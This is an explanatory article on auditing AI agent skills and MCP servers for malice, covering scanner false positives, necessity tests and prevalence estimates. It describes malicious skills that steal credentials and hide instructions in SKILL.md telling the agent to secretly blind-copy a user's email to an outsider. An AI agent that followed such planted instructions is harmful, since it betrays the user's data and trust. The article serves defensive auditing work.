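# Separating dual-use from malicious behaviour in security audits of AI tools

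## What is audited, and what a finding does and does not show

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions such as reading files, running commands and calling online services. Much of what an agent can do comes from add-ons, and most people who install an add-on know nothing about the person who wrote it. A security audit is an attempt to determine, ideally before anyone installs an add-on, whether it would act against its user.

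Legitimate and malicious add-ons look alike at the level of single operations. To log in to a calendar, a calendar tool reads an API key (a secret string that identifies an account to an online service) and sends it over the network. A tool written to steal keys performs the same two operations. Operations that both kinds of tool perform are called dual-use, and much of an auditor's work is deciding which kind of tool is performing them.

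### Agent skills and MCP servers

An agent skill is a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, gives a name, a description and written instructions for some kind of task. The folder may also hold scripts and reference documents. When an agent uses the skill, it loads the instructions into its context, the text the model works from, and follows them. People find skills on public hubs such as SkillsMP and ClawHub, which serves users of the self-hosted assistant OpenClaw. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that SkillsMP indexes over four million skill files.

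An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a shared format for calling tools. Some MCP servers run on another organisation's machine and receive only what the agent sends them. Others run as a process on the user's computer, usually with the same access to files as the user. In both cases, the server supplies a written description of each tool, which the model reads. *MALICIOUS SKILLBENCH* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that attackers can use this description too.

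*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that installing a skill typically gives it the full privileges of the local user, with little scrutiny or confirmation. Unit 42, a threat-research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, adds that nothing isolates a skill's logic from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can act through accounts where the agent has already logged in. The attacker needs no software exploit. A skill's ability to reach credentials or run commands is therefore very little evidence that it is malicious, since nearly every skill has that ability.

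An audit also has to cover a skill's written instructions, as well as its code. Liu and colleagues found one skill, ostensibly for handling email, that told the agent to add an outside address as a blind copy on messages, without asking the user's permission or mentioning it. These instructions were plain English sentences in SKILL.md, so a scanner that reads only code would have missed them, and an agent that follows instructions would carry them out with its ordinary email access. Across the malicious skills in the study, the researchers labelled 632 instances of attack techniques and located 532 of them (84.2%) in SKILL.md files, against 8.5% in executable code. A single publisher produced well over half of those instances from one template, so the exact share partly reflects that publisher's habits.

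### One pair of operations, two meanings

ClawCall is a skill that makes phone calls for its user, for example to confirm an appointment. It takes an API key and sends it to the ClawCall service's server. That service issued the key, so this is ordinary authentication. Yang and colleagues found ClawCall among the benign skills that scanners had blocked.

A skill named rankaj was presented as a weather tool. The security company Koi (2026) audited ClawHub and found that the skill read the file that holds the settings and secrets for the user's bot, then posted the contents to an outside address unrelated to weather.

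Both skills take a secret and send it to a server, so a scanner that records only those two operations will record the same result for both. The cases differ in whose secret it was, who runs the server, and whether the advertised task calls for the exchange. A weather tool might have good reason to send a key to a weather service, but it has no reason to send the whole settings file anywhere.

### Five conclusions that audits blur

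A *malicious* tool is intentionally built to act against the user or without the user's authority. Liu and colleagues, for example, count a skill as malicious only when its implementation points to deliberate abuse rather than an incidental bug.

A *vulnerable* tool has an honest author but contains a weakness that somebody else could exploit. Yang and colleagues mention skills that follow comments on proposed code changes, so any outsider who can post a comment can influence the agent. An *over-privileged* tool asks for more access than its task needs but doesn't necessarily misuse it. Liu and colleagues give excessive permissions their lowest severity grade and describe them as poor hygiene.

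A tool can also be *harmful in purpose though honest with its installer*. For example, a skill might openly offer to compile dossiers on private individuals for harassment. The installer gets what the description promised, and the victim is a third party. Searching for hidden behaviour will not settle whether a hub should carry such a tool. Finally, a *benign* tool does what its description promises, has access that fits its purpose, and harms nobody.

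The distinctions matter because each kind of skill needs a different response. A hub should remove a malicious skill and warn the people who installed it. A vulnerable skill needs a patch, an over-privileged one needs narrower permissions, and an openly harmful one should be handled under the hub's content rules. If an audit labels all four "unsafe", its readers cannot tell which response is needed.

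Wang and colleagues had the same problem when they merged 13 public datasets whose makers used words like "malicious" and "suspicious" in incompatible ways. They gave each of 182,699 records one of five intent labels. *Malicious* (8,779 records) requires the source to support a claim of intentional malicious or unauthorised behaviour. *Vulnerable* (1,451) covers a reported weakness without sufficient evidence of intent. *Harmful or dual-use* (139) covers cases that can facilitate harm but that Wang and colleagues do not treat as intentionally malicious skills. *Benign* (142,490) means the source presents the record as normal or safe, and *uncertain* (29,840) covers signals too weak or ambiguous for any stronger claim.

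The scheme does not map perfectly onto the five conclusions. Over-privilege has no label. The label "dual-use" describes a whole case, whereas a dual-use operation is a single step that any sort of tool might take. The label "uncertain" describes the evidence rather than the tool, and this is probably the scheme's most useful feature. For one large marketplace dataset, Wang and colleagues classify even a scanner's verdict of "malicious" as "uncertain", because there is no stronger evidence than the scanner's result.

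The counts are not a reliable measure of the make-up of the skill ecosystem. Automated scanners or similar signals labelled 169,676 of the records, so "benign" often means only that a record was not flagged. Wang and colleagues accepted 2,251 benign examples as good enough for testing detectors.

### Findings, verdicts and errors

A finding is an auditor's or scanner's record that a tool does something security-sensitive, or tells the agent to do it. Each finding has a severity grade, commonly from low to critical. The verdict is the decision about the whole tool. Scanners often use a fixed rule to turn findings into a verdict. Under the settings that Yang and colleagues tested, Cisco's skill-scanner blocks a skill if any finding is graded high or critical, while NVIDIA's skillspector adds up severity scores and blocks the skill if the total reaches a threshold.

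Severity usually depends on the type of behaviour. Liu and colleagues rate harvesting credentials from environment variables (named settings that the operating system passes to a program) as critical. The simplified search pattern they publish for it matches code that reads a variable whose name contains a word such as "key" or "token". Many legitimate tools load their own keys this way and would match, so Liu and colleagues treat a match only as a reason to look further. The severity grade estimates how bad the behaviour would be if it were hostile, and gives almost no indication of how likely that is.

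A scanner can flag legitimate code for two reasons. Sometimes it misidentifies what the code does. Yang and colleagues found a scanner that mistook an ordinary JavaScript function declaration for code that builds and runs other code at runtime. In other cases, called benign true positives, the scanner correctly reports a behaviour that proves legitimate. For example, the ClawCall skill does transmit an API key, as the scanner reported. A better search pattern would fix the JavaScript error but wouldn't help with ClawCall, because the auditor has to know what the key is for.

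The usual error measures apply to whole tools, so a benign tool blocked because of a benign true positive counts as a *false* positive. The counts below come from a test by Yang and colleagues of skill-vetter, an agent skill that leads a coding agent through a security review. The test used Qwen3.6 as the underlying model, and the counts exclude four skills that produced errors instead of verdicts.

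| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 822 | 62 | 884 |
| Benign skills | 37 | 552 | 589 |

The audit flags 822 of 884 malicious tools, a recall of 93.0%. It also flags 37 of 589 benign tools, a false-positive rate of 6.3%. Of the 859 tools it flags, 822 are malicious, a precision of 95.7%.

Precision depends heavily on the share of tools that are malicious, so a precision figure quoted without that share is nearly meaningless. Most of the tools in this test set were malicious. If a hub held 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, and the scanner kept the same recall and false-positive rate, it would flag 93 of the malicious skills and about 620 of the benign ones, and its precision would fall to roughly 13%.

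### How many malicious skills there are

In February 2026 Koi published an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. An OpenClaw bot did much of the work, and the researcher Oren Yomtov validated each finding. Koi counted 341 malicious skills, 335 of them from what looked like a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The campaign's skills had professional-looking documentation, with a prerequisites section that told users to first install a helper program, which was malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which takes saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. By 16 February the hub had grown past 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious skills had reached 824.

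In January 2026, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two community registries, skills.rest and SkillsMP, which mostly index public code repositories. They narrowed these to 4,287 candidates by pattern matching on the scripts and instructions, with help from a language model. They then ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials and monitored its network traffic and file access. In these runs, 762 candidates triggered an indicator, for example by sending a planted credential to an outside server. Two of the researchers independently reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious. Most of the other 605 were benign tools with security-related functions, such as password managers and penetration-testing utilities (programs for probing one's own defences), which makes them a large natural collection of benign true positives.

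Koi's first audit found about 12% of skills malicious, and Liu and colleagues found 0.16%. The figures measure different things. Koi counted each upload in a single marketplace that one campaign was flooding at the time. Liu and colleagues searched broad indexes and counted a skill only if it visibly misbehaved within a minute and two reviewers then judged it malicious. A skill that merely contains instructions for a human to download something might well do nothing suspicious in such a test.

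Copies inflate some totals as well. *MalSkillBench* (2026), another collection of malicious skills, lists 703 from ClawHub, posted by 50 accounts; after Yang and colleagues removed duplicates, 193 were left. One publisher accounts for 85 of the 157 in Liu and colleagues' data. The published totals disagree even for ClawHavoc alone. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) gives a range from 341 to 1,184. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco's statement that over 800 malicious skills made up roughly 20% of the registry, but Koi's own numbers imply under 8%.

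The figure of 157 could be too low or too high. Liu and colleagues call it a lower bound. They rechecked 413 of the unconfirmed candidates and judged that 93.2% contained dormant triggers that the short test had not set off. If that held for all the unconfirmed candidates, the count would be missing thousands of malicious skills, though this is hard to reconcile with their report that most of the 605 were benign. Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 and upheld only 95 as malicious, reclassifying 34 as benign and the other 28 as risky or of unclear intent. Liu and colleagues cite the registries' removal of all 157 after disclosure as support for their count, but this is weak evidence because a registry has little to lose by deleting a skill that researchers have reported.

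The threat is real, since even the stricter re-examination left 95 skills that somebody had built to harm users. But competent reviewers sometimes drew different conclusions from the same files, which is a good reason to fix the order of the questions in advance.

### The order of an audit

The auditor first establishes the tool's purpose, because whether access is needed depends on what the tool is for. The auditor then checks whether the stated task requires the access. The rankaj skill fails this check because a weather forecast does not require the bot's whole settings file. Necessary access may still be too broad, so the auditor also checks what it reaches, where the data goes, how long the access lasts and what the user has agreed to. ClawCall, for example, needs an account to place calls, and it sends its key back to the service that issued it.

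The auditor weighs counterevidence only after that. Counterevidence is checkable evidence that the suspicious behaviour has a benign explanation. A reassuring sentence in the tool's description does not qualify by itself, since an attacker can write that too. The auditor then lowers the finding, keeps it, or passes it to a person. The auditor also rechecks later, because the tool may change after the audit and some decisions to lower a finding will be wrong.

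## What follows when every privileged operation counts as malicious

The simplest audit skips the questions about purpose and bounds, and labels a tool malicious if it performs any operation that attackers use, such as reading a key or running a downloaded script. Few people would defend this rule, but a hub applies something close to it whenever it blocks every skill on which a scanner reports a finding. The rule catches most attacks, but it also flags every legitimate tool that performs the same operations. Several research groups have now measured how many do.

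### Three scanners on the same 140 skills

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *The Devil Wears Markdown*. They collected 700 skills, used 560 for tuning, and tested three open-source scanners on the other 140 (80 malicious, 60 benign). The first, YARA, matches files against signatures such as text strings and byte sequences. The second, OSS-Detect-Backdoor, is Microsoft's rule-based scanner for backdoors in open-source packages. Only the third, Cisco's skill-scanner, was designed for agent skills. The researchers ran it both in its default form and with its optional language-model analyser, which used a small model, Qwen3:8B.

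YARA, OSS-Detect-Backdoor and the default Cisco scanner produced lists of alerts, so Truong-Le and colleagues used the tuning set to choose how many alerts would make a skill count as malicious. For Cisco they chose one alert, which is almost the same as the simple rule that every privileged operation counts as malicious.

| Configuration | Rule for calling a skill malicious | Malicious skills flagged (of 80) | Benign skills flagged (of 60) |
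|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 6 or more alerts | 26 | 17 |
| YARA | 11 or more alerts | 73 | 49 |
| Cisco, default | 1 or more alerts | 73 | 33 |
| Cisco with language model | the scanner's own "unsafe" verdict | 68 | 40 |

Cisco's default scanner caught 91% of the attacks and flagged 55% of the benign skills. With the language model added, it caught five fewer attacks and flagged seven more benign skills. The two configurations used different decision rules, so the model may not account for the whole difference. The skill-vetter review that Yang and colleagues tested, which used a better model in a different set-up, flagged only 6.3% of benign skills.

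Some common summary scores hide how poor these results are. YARA and Cisco with the language model both had an F1 score of 0.72, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Flagging all 140 skills without opening them would have scored 0.73.

Two-thirds of the benign skills in the full collection came from a curated public list, and Truong-Le and colleagues did not check them for security problems. A few of the apparent false alarms may therefore have been correct, but mislabelling seems unlikely to explain 33 out of 60.

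### Why counting alerts fails

Tolerating a few alerts and blocking only the tools that collect many works only if malicious tools tend to collect more alerts than benign ones, and for two of the scanners they didn't. YARA raised an average of 105.8 alerts per benign skill and 60.1 per malicious skill, while OSS-Detect-Backdoor averaged 11.7 and 6.3. A few benign skills with very high counts raise these averages (one had 814 YARA alerts), but the medians also differ little between the two groups. For YARA, the median was 55 for benign skills and 54.5 for malicious ones, and for OSS-Detect-Backdoor it was 1 and 2.

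AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious skill has more alerts than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. On the tuning set, it was 0.47 for YARA, 0.49 for OSS-Detect-Backdoor and 0.72 for Cisco. Random guessing gives 0.50, so no alert threshold could have made the first two useful for telling malicious skills from benign ones.

The most likely explanation is that an alert count mostly measures how much a tool does. Each extra script or network call is another chance for a rule to match, so a thorough and honest tool accumulates alerts. A malicious tool may need to do very little. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a skill whose whole attack was a single configuration line that sent the user's queries through a proxy server the attacker controlled.

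The same effect appears when a hub adds up alerts over a whole project. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that at least one scanner had flagged 19.3% of skills on the marketplace Skills.sh, but 45.9% of the code repositories behind those skills held at least one flagged skill. The figure rose to 61.4% for repositories with heavily installed skills, even though scanners flagged only 16.2% of skills with more than 1,000 installs. The repository figures are higher because repositories hold several skills each. If every skill had an independent 19.3% chance of a flag, a repository of ten would have an 88% chance of containing at least one flagged skill.

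Pattern rules also match text *about* attacks. In *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, Churchill (2026) reports running NVIDIA's SkillSpector on the skills installed at his company, Workloft. The scanner marked 15 of them "do not install", and almost all of those were official plugins from the vendor. One was flagged for prompt injection because a passage warning the agent against such attacks quoted a typical malicious phrase. The proportions mean little, since this is one company's toolkit and Churchill more or less took official status as proof that a plugin wasn't malicious. The misread warning is still a clear example of how such errors arise.

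King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, tested the extreme case. They recorded 4,047 sessions in which an agent worked inside a container while a tracer logged its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or start another program. Some sessions contained a planted attack. They then applied the default rules of Falco, a widely used open-source engine that flags suspicious system calls, leaving out the rules that needed data they had not recorded. Every session triggered at least one rule, so recall and the false-positive rate were both 100%.

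Falco's default rules suit a long-running server, where a new shell or a read of the system's password file is unusual. The agent in these sessions, the command-line version of Claude, starts a shell whenever it runs a command and opens the same sensitive files during routine start-up. The rule against unexpected shells fired in 99.3% of benign sessions and 99.2% of malicious ones. Using the number of distinct rules that fired to separate malicious from benign sessions gave an AUC of about 0.57.

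The recordings contained usable evidence. Detectors that King and colleagues trained on the same system calls reached AUCs between 0.73 and 0.92 on attack families absent from the training data. Even among the Falco rules, the one for connections to non-standard ports fired about three times as often in malicious sessions (13.4% against 4.6%). Rules help when they target behaviour that is unusual *for an agent*, and hardly any privileged operation is unusual for one.

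A scanner can raise false alarms and still miss most attacks. King and colleagues also ran Cisco's separate scanner for MCP servers, which reads only the tool descriptions a server publishes. It caught 15.9% of the attacks and flagged 16.3% of the sessions in which no attack had taken effect.

### What an advisory on ClawHub is worth

*ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, provides a much larger dataset. It contains scan results for 67,453 ClawHub skills as they stood on 31 May 2026. Each skill has a verdict from the registry and results from up to three scanners. VirusTotal pools about seventy antivirus engines and reputation services, a static scanner matches patterns, and SkillSpector assesses a skill's instructions and declared capabilities, partly with a language model. The registry classified 41,743 skills as clean, 25,504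 as suspicious and 206 as malicious. "Suspicious" means that somebody should review the skill before trusting it.

SkillSpector raised advisories on 48.7% of all the skills, including 32.7% of those the registry judged clean. Koc and colleagues say that an advisory describes a risk the user takes on and should not block installation by itself. The results support this, because a hub that blocked every skill with an advisory would lose almost half its catalogue and stop only 14 of the 206 skills its own review had judged malicious.

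That last figure is weak evidence about SkillSpector's recall, because Koc and colleagues report that the other 192 malicious skills had no SkillSpector result at all. By that account, SkillSpector raised an advisory on every malicious skill it assessed. Koc and colleagues read the low share as a sign that SkillSpector and antivirus engines check for different kinds of risk, which is surely true in part.

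Some kinds of advisory are far more telling than others, though the published comparison can mislead. Koc and colleagues note that "data exfiltration" appears on more clean skills (1,196) than suspicious ones (996), but there are many more clean skills overall. The table below therefore divides each count by the number of skills with that verdict.

| SkillSpector category | Share of clean skills | Share of suspicious skills | Ratio |
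|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 2.9% | 3.9% | 1.4 |
| Excess privilege in tool access | 11.0% | 19.8% | 1.8 |
| Supply chain | 1.4% | 2.9% | 2.1 |
| Privilege escalation | 0.6% | 2.1% | 3.4 |
| Tool poisoning (manipulative tool descriptions) | 3.9% | 13.6% | 3.5 |
| Dangerous code execution | 0.7% | 5.2% | 7.2 |

"Data exfiltration" is about 1.4 times as common among suspicious skills as among clean ones, "dangerous code execution" is about 7 times as common, and an advisory of any kind is 2.3 times as common. "Data exfiltration", the most alarming label in the list, is therefore weaker evidence than the average advisory. This makes sense because the label also covers actions that users request. For example, a skill that summarises a user's email and posts the summary to a chat channel, as the user asked, moves private data out of the mailbox.

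These ratios warrant some caution because a language model produced the verdicts after receiving the results of all three scanners, including SkillSpector's. The model was GPT-5.5 for 99.6% of the skills. Some of the apparent agreement between advisories and verdicts may exist only because the model relied on the scanners' results. This probably exaggerates the ratios, but nobody has yet published human labels for these skills that would show by how much.

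Requiring several scanners to agree would reduce false alarms, but it would also discard most detections. Of the ClawHub skills that any scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one. All three scanners flagged just 468 skills, and at most 14 of those can be among the 206 malicious ones. Holzbauer and colleagues found similar disagreement with a different set of scanners. Of the 27,111 skills that all five of their scanners examined, at least one scanner flagged 8,402, and all five flagged 33.

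### How many flags are right

The test set of Truong-Le and colleagues was more than half malicious, and real registries are nothing like that. Section by section of a hub the share varies, but Liu and colleagues' count of 157 malicious skills among 98,380 is a reasonable starting point for a broad index. The number of wrong flags for each right one is then

(benign skills ÷ malicious skills) × (false-positive rate ÷ recall).

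The first factor is 98,223 ÷ 157, or about 626, the number of benign skills a hub would block for each malicious one if it blocked everything. The second factor measures how much a scanner improves on blocking everything. For Cisco's default configuration it is 0.55 ÷ 0.91, or about 0.6, which leaves about 377 false flags for each correct one. The scanner would flag about 143 malicious skills and 54,000 benign ones, for a precision of about 0.26%.

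| Policy | Wrong flags per right flag | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every skill | 626 | 0.16% |
| YARA | 560 | 0.18% |
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 545 | 0.18% |
| Cisco with language model | 491 | 0.20% |
| Cisco, default | 377 | 0.26% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues' own system | 61 | 1.6% |

The system in the last row also runs each skill in a sandbox, an isolated environment. On the same test, it had a recall of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.083. That is a large improvement by the field's standards, but over 98% of its flags on a registry like this would still be wrong.

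Both inputs are uncertain. Liu and colleagues describe their count of 157 as a lower bound, but Yang and colleagues upheld only 95 of those. If the true number were ten times as high, Cisco's default scanner would still raise about 37 false flags for every correct one. The ratio is much lower on a hub under attack, where a larger share of skills is malicious. At the 12% that Koi found on ClawHub during the ClawHavoc campaign, it falls to between 4 and 5 for Cisco's scanner and below 1 for the system with the sandbox.

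Sixty benign skills is also a small sample. Five false alarms in 60 are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 18%, which would put the better system's precision between 0.7% and 3.6%. For half of its alerts to be correct at this prevalence, a scanner with Cisco's recall would need a false-positive rate of about 0.15%, or 1 benign skill in 690. A test on 60 benign skills could not establish a rate that low, because even a scanner that raised no false alarms in the test might have a true rate near 5%.

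The figure of 377 may be too pessimistic for Cisco's scanner as people actually use it, because it counts any alert as a verdict, and hubs can ignore low-severity alerts. Holzbauer and colleagues report that the scanner failed 14.0% of skills on Skills.sh, far below 55%. But if malicious skills are as rare there as in Liu and colleagues' data, even perfect recall would give a precision of only about 1.1%. In that data, the best method Liu and colleagues tried that relied on static matching alone also had a precision of at most 1.1%.

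A third estimate of precision is also low. Holzbauer and colleagues took 2,887 cases that both Cisco's scanner and a language-model analyser had flagged, and compared each skill with its surrounding project. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. This figure is not a true precision, because the judgement was automated and used partial extracts of each project, and a patient attacker could build a convincing project around a bad skill. Still, these estimates come from different registries and methods, and none is much above 1 or 2%.

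### When blocking by default pays

Blocking skills can be reasonable even when precision is low. A stolen password or an emptied cryptocurrency wallet can do serious harm, and the loss may be permanent. When a skill is wrongly blocked, users can usually find another one, and the blocked skill's author can appeal.

The trade can be made exact. Let q be the precision of a flag, M the cost of letting a malicious tool through, and B the cost of wrongly blocking a benign one. Letting a flagged tool through costs qM on average, while blocking it costs (1 − q)B. Blocking is cheaper when

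M ÷ B > (1 − q) ÷ q.

The right-hand side is the number of wrong flags per right one. With Cisco's default configuration, blocking is worthwhile once a missed attack does more harm than about 377 wrong blocks. If, for illustration, a wrong block wastes 15 minutes of a user's time, the break-even point is about 94 hours, or a little over two working weeks. Many credential thefts would do a company more harm than that. On these terms, the case for blocking by default is good, and on a hub during a campaign like ClawHavoc it is overwhelming.

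The argument weakens when the comparison is with a better audit. At the same prevalence, switching from the system with the sandbox to Cisco's default scanner would catch about 10 more malicious skills and block about 45,800 more benign ones, or nearly 4,700 wrong blocks for each extra catch. Even those extra catches may not be real, because the difference in recall came from five skills in a test set of 80.

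The more basic reply is that the calculation allows only two actions, blocking a tool or letting it in with full privileges. A hub can also have someone review the flagged tool. If the reviewer is reliable, review is better than blocking whenever the loss from reviewing is less than (1 − q)B, which at these precisions is nearly B, the full loss from a wrong block. One review also serves everyone who might install the skill, whereas a wrong block inconveniences all of them. *SkillScreen* (2026) uses this approach and is designed for high recall, with high-scoring skills sent to human review.

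The false-positive rate matters even to a hub that never blocks skills automatically, because every false positive adds to the review queue. At 15 minutes each, the roughly 54,000 flags from Cisco's default scanner would take nearly seven person-years to review. *Technical Report* (2026) describes a scan of ClawHub in which researchers confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand but did not have time to review everything their detectors had flagged. An automated second check can reduce the number of flags that people need to review. Holzbauer and colleagues' comparison with the surrounding project cost under one cent per case, so running it on all 54,000 flags would cost roughly $525, though it only works for skills that have a project to compare.

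Sandboxing and limited permissions reduce M, the other side of the inequality. If running a skill without access to the user's real credentials removed 90% of the expected loss from an attack, the original loss would have to equal the loss from about 3,770 wrong blocks, instead of 377, for blocking to break even. But an email skill needs access to email, and a malicious one can abuse that access. These measures are most useful for the many flagged tools that could do their job with less access.

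For these reasons, blocking by default seems defensible mainly as a temporary measure, for a hub facing an active attack campaign or for an organisation with unusually valuable secrets and little need for new tools. It looks hard to justify as a permanent policy for a general registry.

### Harms that the calculation leaves out

Treating B as a fixed loss per wrong block ignores the effects of repeated false alarms, one of which is that people stop reading the alerts. Koc and colleagues cite studies of software developers who routinely ignored or suppressed warnings from code-analysis tools. Churchill, drawing on experience rather than measurement, describes the same habit among teams that used such scanners for years. The habit is easy to understand. With 377 false alarms for every real attack, a reviewer who checks 20 flags a day will see a real attack about once every 19 working days,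 and would be right 99.7% of the time by approving every flag unread.

False alarms tire reviewers, which undermines the high recall that was supposed to justify those alarms. A scanner may flag 91% of malicious skills, but if tired reviewers approve half of those, the audit stops fewer than half of the attacks. A scanner with lower recall and a shorter list of flagged skills could easily protect more users.

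A rule against privileged operations also wrongly blocks security tools more than others, because password managers must handle passwords and penetration-testing tools carry out attacks on purpose. Security tools made up most of the false leads from Liu and colleagues' sandbox, and 4.9% of the 413 unconfirmed candidates that the researchers rechecked. A hub that removes these tools leaves its users less able to protect themselves, and some users will presumably get them from places where nobody has scanned them.

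The last harm is to honest disclosure. Scanners check descriptions and instructions as well as code, so a plain statement that a skill uses a login token can trigger a rule. Koc and colleagues found sensitive-data vocabulary in about four-fifths of ClawHub skills, and SkillSpector gave a score of 100 to one skill that openly explains how it uses the user's session token to copy meeting notes. If a frank description gets a skill blocked and a vague one does not, authors have a reason to be vague. This is a prediction from incentives, and the effect may be small. It would still harm audits, because an auditor judging whether a tool needs its access has to start from the author's stated purpose.

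## Deciding whether the tool's purpose needs the access

An auditor first applies the necessity test to each finding, checking whether the tool could do its advertised job without the access. The auditor writes down the tool's purpose and lists the capabilities that purpose requires before reading the findings, then checks whether each finding is on the list.

### Purpose first, findings second

*SKILLLITE* describes an auditing system that automates this procedure. A small language model reads a skill's SKILL.md file and writes down the skill's goal and the capabilities "necessary and proportionate" to it. Separate programs search the whole package for sensitive operations, and the model then judges whether those operations fit the goal. Network access and command execution are normal for a skill that deploys software to a server, but not for one that processes documents.

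The table below shows that contrast for two imaginary tools. One publishes a website to the user's hosting account, and the other converts Word files to PDF on the user's computer.

| Observed operation | Website publisher | Document converter |
|---|---|---|
| Reads files in a folder the user names | Expected | Expected |
| Runs another program | Expected, to build the site | Expected only for a conversion program |
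| Reads the hosting account's API key | Expected | Unexpected |
| Sends files to an outside server | Expected, if the host runs the server | Unexpected |
| Reads passwords saved in the browser | Unexpected | Unexpected |

The list has to name objects as well as types of operation. An entry for "network access" alone would cover both publishing a website and posting the user's passwords to a stranger. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives examples with more useful detail: a weather skill should not need private emails, and a spreadsheet skill should not need unrestricted shell access. The second example does not rule out a spreadsheet skill that runs one particular program.

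The order matters because anyone who has already seen a finding can usually think of a reason for it. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) describes a presentation-editing skill that declared only file access but contained a hidden reverse shell, which lets an outsider run commands on the user's computer. Two language models still classified the skill as safe, and the output of one described evaluating code, encoding text and compressing data as "all necessary for its core functionality". Compression is plausibly necessary, since a PowerPoint file is a compressed archive, but editing slides doesn't require decoding a hidden string and running it as a program.

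Both models had received a list of the skill's declared capabilities, so the list alone is not enough. The auditor should also name the step of the task that uses each operation, and treat the operation as unexpected if no step does.

### How broadly to read a purpose

An auditor could justify any access by reading "helps you work faster" generously enough, but an auditor who read descriptions very literally would flag a tool for saving its report in a folder that its description doesn't name.

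*Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a workable way to separate dual-use from malicious behaviour. It compares descriptions with code in 4,556 skills, counting the whole of SKILL.md as the description. Code may include details that the description omits, as long as they stay within a declared capability. For example, a skill that promises to read local files and produce a summary may write the summary to a specific path that the description doesn't mention.

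The code exceeds the description if it accesses a security-relevant object that the description neither mentions nor implies, such as a type of credential or an outside service. It also exceeds the description if it moves data across a security boundary in a way the description doesn't cover, such as sending a local secret to an outside server. A skill described as only reading some files and running a fixed analysis exceeds its description in both ways if its code reads an API key and sends it out.

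Automated checkers seem more likely to read a description too narrowly than too broadly. The checker that He and colleagues built flagged 487 skills, and human reviewers rejected 74 of those flags. In 70 of these, the description already covered the behaviour in general terms, or the behaviour was an ordinary engineering choice such as logging. The checker also missed 15 real mismatches, but it missed 14 of them because its code analysis did not detect the operation, not because it read the description too broadly.

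Whether access is justified can also depend on what the user asks for. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that analyses code repositories. One user asks for a report that includes details of the computer's set-up and is sent to a configured address. Another asks for a local summary of risky recent changes. Collecting the set-up details and sending the report out is fine for the first user but excessive for the second.

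An auditor who reviews a tool before installation does not know what users will ask, but can write down a few typical requests and check whether each one needs the access. If only an unusual request needs the access, the tool should not use it by default.

### Whether the task could do without the access

Wu, Wang and colleagues turn necessity into an experiment. They remove or disable one action, run the skill again on the same request, and check two things. The run must keep the core steps and side effects that the request calls for, and the output must still meet the user's goal, though it need not be identical to the original output. If both hold, the action was unnecessary. They combine this with a separate check on permission:

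over-privileged = sensitive action AND (not authorised by the request OR unnecessary for it).

One skill in their study, deep-work, tracks and charts periods of concentrated work. When a user asks for a report on the last seven days, the skill also sends the report to a Telegram account and collects network settings and the user's command history to transmit. The user would still get the chart without any of those actions.

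The permission check catches cases that the removal check alone would miss. A skill asked to free up disk space must delete something, but that request does not authorise it to delete the user's photographs.

The removal test can overstate the access a task needs, because it measures what the program needs. A developer can write a tool that stops working whenever an upload fails, so removing the upload breaks the tool even if the task never required one. The auditor should therefore also ask whether a less privileged method would do the job. A website-publishing tool that reads a whole file of secrets to find one key could request only that key. A converter that uploads documents to a web service could often convert them locally, although some jobs, such as recognising handwriting, might work much better with a large model on a server.

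If a less privileged method would work about as well, the task does not need the extra access. This usually means the tool is over-privileged rather than malicious, because honest authors often choose the easiest method.

Features that only add convenience are harder to judge. If a tool stores a copy of its last result to save time, removing that step only makes the tool slower. On a strict reading, the step is unnecessary, and so is keeping a user logged in between sessions. The reviewers in the study by He and colleagues were more lenient. They accepted 108 skills whose main undeclared detail was stored state, settings or session handling, because these details supported a capability that the description already covered.

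A reasonable compromise is to accept convenience as a need when it benefits the user and the tool reads no new secrets and sends data to no new recipient. A saved login passes this test, but sending usage statistics to the tool's author fails, because the author is a new recipient and gets most of the benefit. The task does not need the statistics, though sending them may still be innocent and the user may be happy to agree to it.

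### What an unexpected capability shows

An operation missing from the list is a reason to look further, but it does not prove malice. *SKILLLITE* likewise passes unexpected behaviour on for further examination instead of treating it as conclusive.

Wu, Wang and colleagues found that 8,328 of 68,312 skills contained at least one action that seemed out of line with the skill's declared function. A second check, which tested those actions on concrete requests, ruled out about a fifth of these skills and left 6,590. The remaining skills are over-privileged but not necessarily malicious, since the count deliberately includes skills from honest developers whose instructions or scripts were too broad.

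In *SKILLLITE*, knowing a tool's purpose mainly helped expose attacks, rather than prevent false alarms by explaining access that looks bad out of context. The test used 2,863 malicious and 1,643 benign skills. The full system had a recall of 0.961 and a false-positive rate of 0.050. Without the intent analysis, recall fell to 0.292 and the false-positive rate to 0.002. The analysis therefore exposed roughly 1,900 more attacks and caused about 80 more false alarms.

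This is probably because many honest tools read keys and run commands, so without a stated purpose, a cautious model has no grounds to call any one of them malicious. If the stated purpose is to convert documents, reading a key looks out of place.

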